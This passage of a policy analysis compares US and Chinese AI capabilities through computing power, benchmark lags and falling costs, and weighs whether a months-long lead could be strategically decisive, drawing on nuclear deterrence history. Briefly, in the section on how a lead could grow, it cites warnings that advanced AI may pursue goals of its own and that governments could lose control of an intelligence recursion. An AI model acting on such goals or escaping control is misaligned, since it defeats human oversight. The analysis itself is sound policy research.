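By this measure the American lead is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share is rising, and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

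The same article puts China's share of AI chips, counted individually, at 18 percent. Since China has 10 percent of the computing power, its chips are about half as powerful, on average, as those elsewhere. American export controls bar legal sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies rely more on weaker ones. Counting chips is therefore misleading in the same way as counting nuclear warheads with very different yields.

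The ratio can also be turned into a lag. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American computing power grew at that rate, the United States had as much as China has now

7 × log₂(72/10) ≈ 20 months ago.

These figures may slightly understate what China has. Epoch's estimates by country are based mainly on customs records, which smugglers try to evade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz thinks the difference fits a pattern of smuggling but is not proof of it.

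Electricity is another limit, since a data center can run only as many chips as its power supply allows. National shares of AI electricity use are harder to estimate than shares of chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch list of more than 60 very large sites that were operating or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. But the list covers only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may not be representative. China's share of the electricity is probably higher than its share of the computing capacity, because its weaker chips usually need more electricity to do the same work.

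Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the world's chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Production of AI chips depends on the supply of a type of fast memory, so they projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips it could serve, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour work week, so this is about 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

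The table splits those totals among countries according to their shares of computing power since 2022. This calculation assumes that the shares stay the same and that every chip runs agents, so the table shows only rough proportions.

| Model that the agents use | United States (72 percent) | China (10 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's most capable | 24 to 120 million | 3 to 17 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 1.4 billion | about 190 million |

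China could therefore run more copies of the cheaper model than the United States could run of the best ones. Many adequate agents may be worth more than a few excellent ones for routine tasks that split easily into parts, but extra copies may be useless for a problem that only the best model can solve. The United States could also use the cheaper model, and would then again have seven times as many copies as China.

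Raw computing power is an imperfect guide to the number of copies, because chips differ in how well they run models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold that year, because newer chips had improved more at running agents than in arithmetic speed. If China's older or weaker chips also run agents less well for their arithmetic speed, its share of inference compute is below 10 percent.

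A company also cannot devote all its chips to one purpose. If it uses more of them for its own research, it has fewer left for paying customers or for training its next model. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Company spending is only a rough guide to how the American total is divided, since some companies rent chips, some buy them and Google designs its own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third relative to OpenAI's each year.

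### Who uses AI

A country can have excellent AI models that its firms, government offices and armed forces hardly use. Some scholars think a technology's spread through an economy matters more to national power than its invention.

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, though the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). In *The Epoch Brief* for October, Stewart (2026) reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled, and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

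None of these figures shows which country is ahead in adoption. The number of users does not distinguish a clerk who asks a chatbot to correct a letter from a company that has reorganized its work around agents. Better measures for firms would be the share of work that AI does and how much AI adds to output. Government use is harder to value because most public services have no market price.

Armed forces are the hardest to compare. They keep much of their AI use secret, and it is hard to tell from a contract or trial program whether soldiers would rely on the system in a war. An army that has spent years building an older model into its logistics and intelligence work might get more from AI than one that has just bought access to a better model. So a three-month lead in public models could matter less than the time it takes to test a system, train people and change procedures.

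AI models also cross borders in a way that nuclear weapons did not. An American firm can run a Chinese open-weight model, and a country with no AI developers of its own can use American or Chinese models. High adoption may therefore show that a country is good at using AI, but not that it could keep doing so if its suppliers cut it off.

### What a lag of seven months amounts to

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its testers record how long skilled people take to do each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new,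 harder tasks whose answers testers can check.

If the horizon doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead of a follower on the same path can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With L = 7.2 and D = 3.6, the leader is two doublings ahead, a factor of 4. If the leader's horizon were 27 hours, the follower's would be a little under 7. The table applies the formula to the lags given above.

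| Comparison | Lag | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | 3.1 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.8 |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 4.7 to 6.9 |

These factors are only illustrative because the lags were measured on other tests. A follower seven months behind on physics questions may be more or less than seven months behind on software.

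The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted its own trends to METR's data and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, or a factor of 1.74 in task length. That factor matches a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3. Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both of its trends continued, open models would be ahead in less than a year, although extending trends fitted to so few models is risky.

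METR's doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of its own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long people took to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. With a 7.2-month lag, a change of that size would put the ratio of the two countries' horizons at about 3.5 to 4.7. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected both countries' models equally would largely cancel out in the ratio.

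If progress speeds up, a lead that stays constant in months grows as a ratio. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, a 7.2-month lead would grow from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16. The opposite happened with nuclear warheads in the 1960s, when the Soviet lag grew longer in time but the American lead shrank as a ratio.

A model that can do tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as useful. A company might split a 27-hour job into four parts and give them to a weaker model, with people checking the work between steps. The difference matters more for jobs that are hard to split or check, but METR's tests provide less evidence about these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A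 lead in coding may therefore come with little or no lead in choosing what research to do.

### The falling price of old capability

Time also helps followers because a given level of AI performance becomes much cheaper after someone first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

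Over a lag of 7.2 months, or 0.6 of a year, a 13-fold annual decline lowers the cost by a factor of

13^0.6 ≈ 4.7.

The cost usually falls faster at first. Roodman and Bye found that it initially fell 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the initial rate, it would fall about 13-fold in 7.2 months. So a follower that reaches the leader's old level may be able to run many more copies for the same money than the leader could at the start.

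Falling costs partly offset China's shortage of chips. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall 7.2-fold in about nine months. If the leader has 7.2 times as much computing power as another country, that country could then run as many copies of a model at a given level as the leader could nine months earlier. The real delay is probably longer, because part of the fall in price may come from lower profit margins, which doesn't save any chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

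Cheaper AI helps the leader too. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. For example, the same company made both o3 and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Falling costs spread old capabilities widely, but they do not by themselves move a follower closer to the frontier.

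A follower's AI may be dangerous even if it trails the leader's. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a widely available open-weight model, published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. In an offline test, the model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It failed against Google's Chrome. The existence of better closed models would have made Firefox users safer only if someone had used those models to fix the browser sooner.

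### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Who is ahead | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | United States | 3 months over the best Chinese open-weight model; 7 months over Chinese models on average since 2023 |
| Best open-weight model | China | about 3 months |
| Computing power since 2022 | United States | about 7 to 1, or 20 months |
| Models in Stanford's 2026 count | United States | 50 to 30 |
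| Leading research papers | China | 41 percent of the total |

The last two rows come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026). The same report put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart and described the two countries as close to parity. That figure and Epoch's seven months can both be true. A percentage gap between scores depends on where the scale starts. If every model received 1,000 extra points, the percentage would shrink although no model had changed. A 2.7 percent gap might take a week or half a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising.

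The choice of tests can change the order of the models as well as the distance between them. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Both American models ranked higher on an outside index, although Moonshot could have claimed a lead over OpenAI by counting wins on the benchmarks it chose.

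### Why models are harder to count than warheads

Analysts could at least agree on the yield of a known bomb, because a ton of TNT is a fixed amount of energy. AI capability has no such unit, so a model that scores 174 on the ECI is not necessarily 3 percent more capable than one that scores 169.

Even converting a lead from points into months is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been about 8 points and four months behind closed ones since January 2026. But it also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Faster recent progress explains part of the difference. The highest score in Epoch's data rose from about 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, and at 20 points a year, 8 points is just under five months of progress. The best score also jumps when companies release new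 models, so the average gap in points need not match the average gap in time.

Benchmarks also become less useful for measuring a lead once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The leader has little room left to improve its score, so a follower can catch up on the test without catching up in general. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, therefore compares open and closed models era by era, using different benchmarks for each. This keeps the tests informative but makes it harder to tell whether the gap is larger in 2026 than it was in 2023.

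AI models are also easier to copy than atomic bombs. A spy who stole the design of a bomb still needed a factory, and plutonium for each bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A follower can also imitate a leading model without stealing it, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The imitation may be worse, but it can save the follower much of the effort of finding out what works. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the model without stealing or imitating it, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

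If a Chinese company stole the best American model tomorrow, the lag in models would fall to zero. It would start to grow again with the next American release, unless the company had also learned from the theft how to build a successor. The American advantage in computing power would still be about 7 to 1, so the United States could run about seven times as many copies of the same model.

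## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones in AI models, but some writers think a lead that short could let one country dominate all the others. They expect AI to take over AI research, which would widen the lead, and then to design weapons that could disable even a nuclear-armed enemy. Critics reply that factories and armies change far more slowly than software, and that a country with well-hidden nuclear missiles could still destroy an attacker's cities. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI this dispute is about, so the evidence is mostly technical reasoning and comparison with earlier weapons. A rival might attack to prevent such a lead, so even a mistaken belief in one could start a war.

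### The claim

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would gain one. He thought that the faster AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the more likely this was.

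Later writers applied the idea to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improved quickly enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale proposes a military test, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

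By that test, the United States had a decisive advantage throughout its nuclear monopoly, because no other country had an arsenal to disable. Yet American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe in a war. A state can therefore be safe from nuclear retaliation and still be unable to dominate its rival.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to shift the balance of power suddenly, as nuclear weapons supposedly did, and it would have to remove a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten retaliation. Nuclear weapons shifted the balance less suddenly than most people assume, since American bombers could not have won a war quickly until years after Hiroshima.

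### How a short lead could grow

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how a small lead could become a large one. It would start with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If the work divided perfectly, 10,000 copies would do the work of a million human researchers. They assume a much smaller overall gain, a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit ten years of progress into one.

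Suppose the leader automates its research L months before the follower, and automation makes progress s times faster. When the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have gained

s × L

months of progress at the old speed. With a tenfold speed-up, a three-month lag would separate the two countries by as much as two and a half years used to. With a twofold speed-up, about what METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, it would separate them by six months.

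The large difference between a million researchers and a tenfold speed-up shows how much depends on other limits. AI researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes chips and time. If progress slowed down again after the first burst, the follower could catch up. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), think that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead and that such a lead may be hard to establish. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.)

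A country that had trained an AI to be an excellent engineer could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because AI agents would turn capital into labor, national power will then depend on how good a country's AI is and how many chips the country has to run it.

The copies could then work on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible results. Better drones, or a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, might let a state overpower its rivals without affecting their nuclear forces. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize those forces, for example with sensors that could find every missile submarine or defenses that could stop every missile. They suggest that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. That comparison leaves out the Spaniards' many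 thousands of local allies and the smallpox that killed much of the Aztec population.

All of this assumes that the leading country controls its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed plan. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a government that started a recursion at full speed would most likely lose control of it.

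### The argument over the unused monopoly

People who expect a decisive lead in AI often cite the American nuclear monopoly as a decisive advantage that its holder chose not to use. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where many people discuss AI risk), led to a long exchange about this. Its author guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive but a two-year lead would not have been.

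The author estimated that each bomb cost about $25 million to make and that, even including development costs, the wartime bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing did. By 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. On these estimates, the United States needed about four years to make the first bombs and another four before they were much better value than ordinary explosives. Several readers offered corrections to the history after the author asked for them.

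One participant argued that the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to use its advantage. Another suggested that it held back because killing millions of people in a war it had started would have been politically unacceptable. If so, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on what its holder is willing to do.

The opponents answered that the United States could not have won this way, because in 1948 it had fewer than 100 bombs and Soviet jet fighters might have shot down its propeller-driven bombers. A defender of the original claim replied that the arsenal was small only because the government had chosen not to exploit its lead. The defender argued that with production at wartime levels, a few bombs on Moscow and the main arms factories would have forced a surrender, and that even the dozen or so weapons of 1948 would have been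 enough if the United States had maintained them properly.

The claim about a dozen bombs is very hard to accept, since the Harmon committee did not expect even attacks on seventy Soviet cities to force a surrender.

The argument about production is stronger. More money would have eased the shortages of bomb material, crews and bases, as it did after 1950. But the United States would have had to start spending soon after the war, when voters wanted the soldiers home. It also had little reason to hurry, because it did not know that its monopoly would last only four years. As one participant pointed out, some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten to twenty years to build a bomb.

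Another participant questioned whether nuclear weapons were special in this respect, arguing that giving one side four years of progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War. On this view, a lead's value depends on how fast the technology is changing, so a few months' lead in a fast-moving field could matter more than several years' lead in a slow one.

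### Whether software escapes the production delay

One of the opponents in the LessWrong exchange nevertheless thought AI might be different, because a program is trivial to copy once someone has written it, whereas the United States needed years after 1945 to produce bombs in quantity. Another participant objected that AI systems "still have to make atoms move" to do serious harm, and a third answered that they could do plenty of harm by moving electrons.

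The third participant is right about cyberattacks, since an AI that finds flaws in a rival's software needs no factory to exploit them. The leading AI companies also already own or rent large numbers of chips to serve customers. If one of them trained a far better model, it could switch those chips to the new model almost at once. Most of the slow physical work would have come before the breakthrough, whereas with nuclear weapons much of it came afterward.

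Chips and electricity would still limit the number of copies. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, which is a large advantage but not a monopoly.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that weapons designed by AI would face a longer delay. If an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production. The armed forces would then have to fit the drones into their units and plans. At each stage people would disagree about what they wanted, and some would hide what they knew.

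Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and another five for building, testing and training. Even if AI reduced the design time to nothing, the weapon would still take five years, half the original time. AI could also speed up the other stages, especially if robots did more of the work, but a lead of a few months would cover only a small part of those five years unless it kept growing.

### How fast an economy and its institutions can change

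Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important industries such as chemicals, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers, spread machine tools more widely, and became the strongest economy. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers.

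If AI follows this pattern, a country whose models are several months behind could still gain more from AI than the leader does. But AI may be easier to adopt than machine tools were, because AI agents could do some of the work of adoption. A country with enough chips might not need to train a generation of engineers. Ding's cases also unfolded over decades, so they are good evidence about which country becomes richest but weaker evidence about whether a sudden breakthrough could win a war in the meantime.

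In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. That gap matters for war because a general cannot try out a plan to destroy another country's nuclear forces before relying on it.

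A frightened government can change its institutions faster than a firm can in normal times. The American military budget nearly tripled within two years of North Korea's invasion of the South. Money and urgency sped up the work, but LeMay still needed several years to turn Strategic Air Command into a force that could devastate the Soviet Union in hours.

Being first might even be a disadvantage if early AI systems cause serious accidents. RAND, an American research organization, suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstand the disruption from AI better.

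### What a nuclear-armed follower could still protect

Fearon argues that a lead in AI would not be decisive, mainly because nuclear weapons would still work. Like Jervis, he thinks the outcome of a crisis between nuclear-armed states depends heavily on which side cares more. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of war.

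Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. In earlier times a determined great power could have conquered it unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, and its government has kept them despite American superiority. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not give a country a safe way to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

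North Korea is an imperfect example because its artillery and missiles could devastate Seoul, the South Korean capital, even without nuclear weapons, and this threat has discouraged attacks on it for decades. A secure second strike protects a government's survival much better than its other interests. A leader in AI might still take over a rival's export markets, break into its computer networks or win a limited war far from the rival's borders. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would lack this protection. The leader therefore couldn't completely dominate rivals that have a secure second strike, but it could still have a great deal of power over most of the world.

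### Whether AI could undermine a second strike

In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani went through the ways AI might threaten a nuclear arsenal. The table combines their account with some of Fearon's suggestions for the defender.

| Obstacle for the attacker | How AI might help | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
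| Missile submarines | combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data; guide underwater drones | quieter submarines; decoys that play recorded engine noise |
| Mobile missile launchers | search more satellite images than human analysts can | netting over roads; dummy launchers; attacks on satellites |
| Command systems | find software flaws and delay the order to launch | separate networks; deep bunkers; orders prepared in advance |
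| Missiles that survive the attack | tell warheads from decoys; design cheaper interceptors | more missiles and decoys; nuclear torpedoes; smuggled bombs |

Submarines are the hardest target because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose most of its large cities. Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI.

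Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about cyberattacks. An AI-assisted attack on command systems might give the attacker enough time to find the submarines and launchers. But Britain's submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a war.

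Fearon thinks this inability to test is the main obstacle to any disarming attack. Thousands of machines and people would have to work correctly at the same moment on the first attempt, and no AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be an impossible computing problem however good the AI is. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI may serve as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective.

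*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues, by contrast, that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military equipment about tenfold. The country leading in AI could then afford swarms of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from tens of millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might make a president more willing to attack.

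His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender would lose a spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, defense would be cheaper than attack.

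That example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even the tenfold fall is uncertain. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the remaining production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some reduction in production costs, because much of the price of parts such as satellite sensors covers design and testing.

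Another problem with his scenario is that the leader would need years to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals could watch it doing so. Unless its lead grew, they would soon have similar AI and could use it to design countermeasures. Winter-Levy thinks a less visible improvement might be more dangerous. If AI suddenly became much better at analyzing intelligence that a government already collected, that government might locate most enemy launchers without building anything a rival could see.

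He frames the question as a race between how fast the leader turns better AI into a military advantage and how fast the follower protects its weapons. If the leader is faster, the follower may be vulnerable for a short period. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the Cold War is a poor guide here because military technology then advanced slowly enough for each side to secure its forces, while AI research might jump years or decades ahead of what a rival could defend against.

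Even then, a president would have to believe that the attack would work. The near-perfect first strike that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee modeled in 1963 still left 51 million Americans dead. AI might greatly reduce the number of enemy weapons that survive. Some American strategists think that would be valuable, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. But if the other side can still retaliate, the advantage is not decisive.

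Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of enemy leaders or officers. He also objects to debates in which one side can assume AI has any power that physics allows, because no defense could survive that assumption. This objection is fair, but nobody can list in advance what a superintelligence would invent. The case that nuclear deterrence would survive is therefore strong for the attacks people have thought of, but uncertain for others.

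### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

If a government believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might act first. American officials faced a similar choice when they worried that their nuclear superiority was a "wasting asset", but they were ahead, whereas in AI the follower would have the stronger reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger already shapes relations between the great powers, and that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other.

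Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying and followed by hidden sabotage (such as corrupting a model's training data), open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to leave data centers vulnerable, place them far from cities, agree on what would provoke an attack, and allow inspections.

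Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this standoff would lack most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no step is clearly the one that should trigger sabotage. Outsiders may not be able to tell what an AI can do. A cyberattack might only delay the project, and the country under attack might retaliate. In 2018 the US government announced that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the uncertain danger of American AI.

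Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain the idea. MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who was responsible. They also think a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would be a clear trigger. Other threats deter rivals without precise limits. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid, although the United States has never announced exactly how it would respond.

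They also answer Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argued that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses it, so it may as well try. To see what the objection depends on, let W be the value of winning the race, a the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K any further harm that the saboteur would do. Giving up is worth zero. Racing is worthwhile if

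(1 − a)W − aK > 0, which means a < W/(W + K).

If K is zero, a state should race unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If K is nine times W, a 10 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. MAIM therefore requires a threat of harm beyond the loss of the project. For Hendrycks and Khoja, that harm comes from the higher steps of the ladder and the cost of protecting a project against attack. But threats to use the higher steps are less believable because those steps are the most likely to start a war.

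Critics and defenders also disagree about timing. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years. Their theory requires the recursion to be slow enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it, but fast enough that the rival cannot simply catch up. Such a range may exist, but it is narrower than they make it seem by discussing the two requirements separately.

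Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans to stop the Chinese bomb as a precedent. Those plans show how hard it is to choose a target, since a raid in 1964 might well have hit the wrong plant. A large data center is easier to see than a secret uranium plant was, but a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a superintelligence. Destroying the data center would also probably only delay the work.

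Governments' beliefs about AI could matter more than what it can do. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller holds that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first even if the attack were technically impossible, according to the editors' introduction to the volume that contains Fearon's chapter. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would have less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This advice is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining easy to disable.

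### What the nuclear comparison can support

Both sides of that disagreement appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting data centers to missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in 1972 because it threatened each side's ability to retaliate. One could equally compare protecting data centers to putting missiles in silos, which made a first strike less attractive. Which comparison fits depends on whether a protected AI project would defend its owner or threaten everyone else, and we can't determine that from nuclear history.

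*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ greatly. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence and the secure second strike, to warn against policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals seem more realistic. She cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one of the works she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

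Her favorable conclusion partly reflects how she chose the works. She included only those that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so researchers who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to appear among the 43. She does report many of their objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon, that private companies build most of it, and that other governments struggle to detect or monitor it.

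The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project. He concluded that even if AI projects were protected as strictly as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, important ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. This is a reason to doubt that a leader could keep a large advantage in knowledge for long, but it doesn't apply to an advantage in chips, which spies cannot copy.

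The nuclear record is much weaker evidence on whether such a lead would be decisive. The researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn against drawing general lessons from a single case. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and the United States, which held it, had too few bombs for a quick victory and strong reasons not to start a war. History therefore cannot show what a more ruthless government would have done with the same lead, or what the American government would have done with a force that was ready to use.
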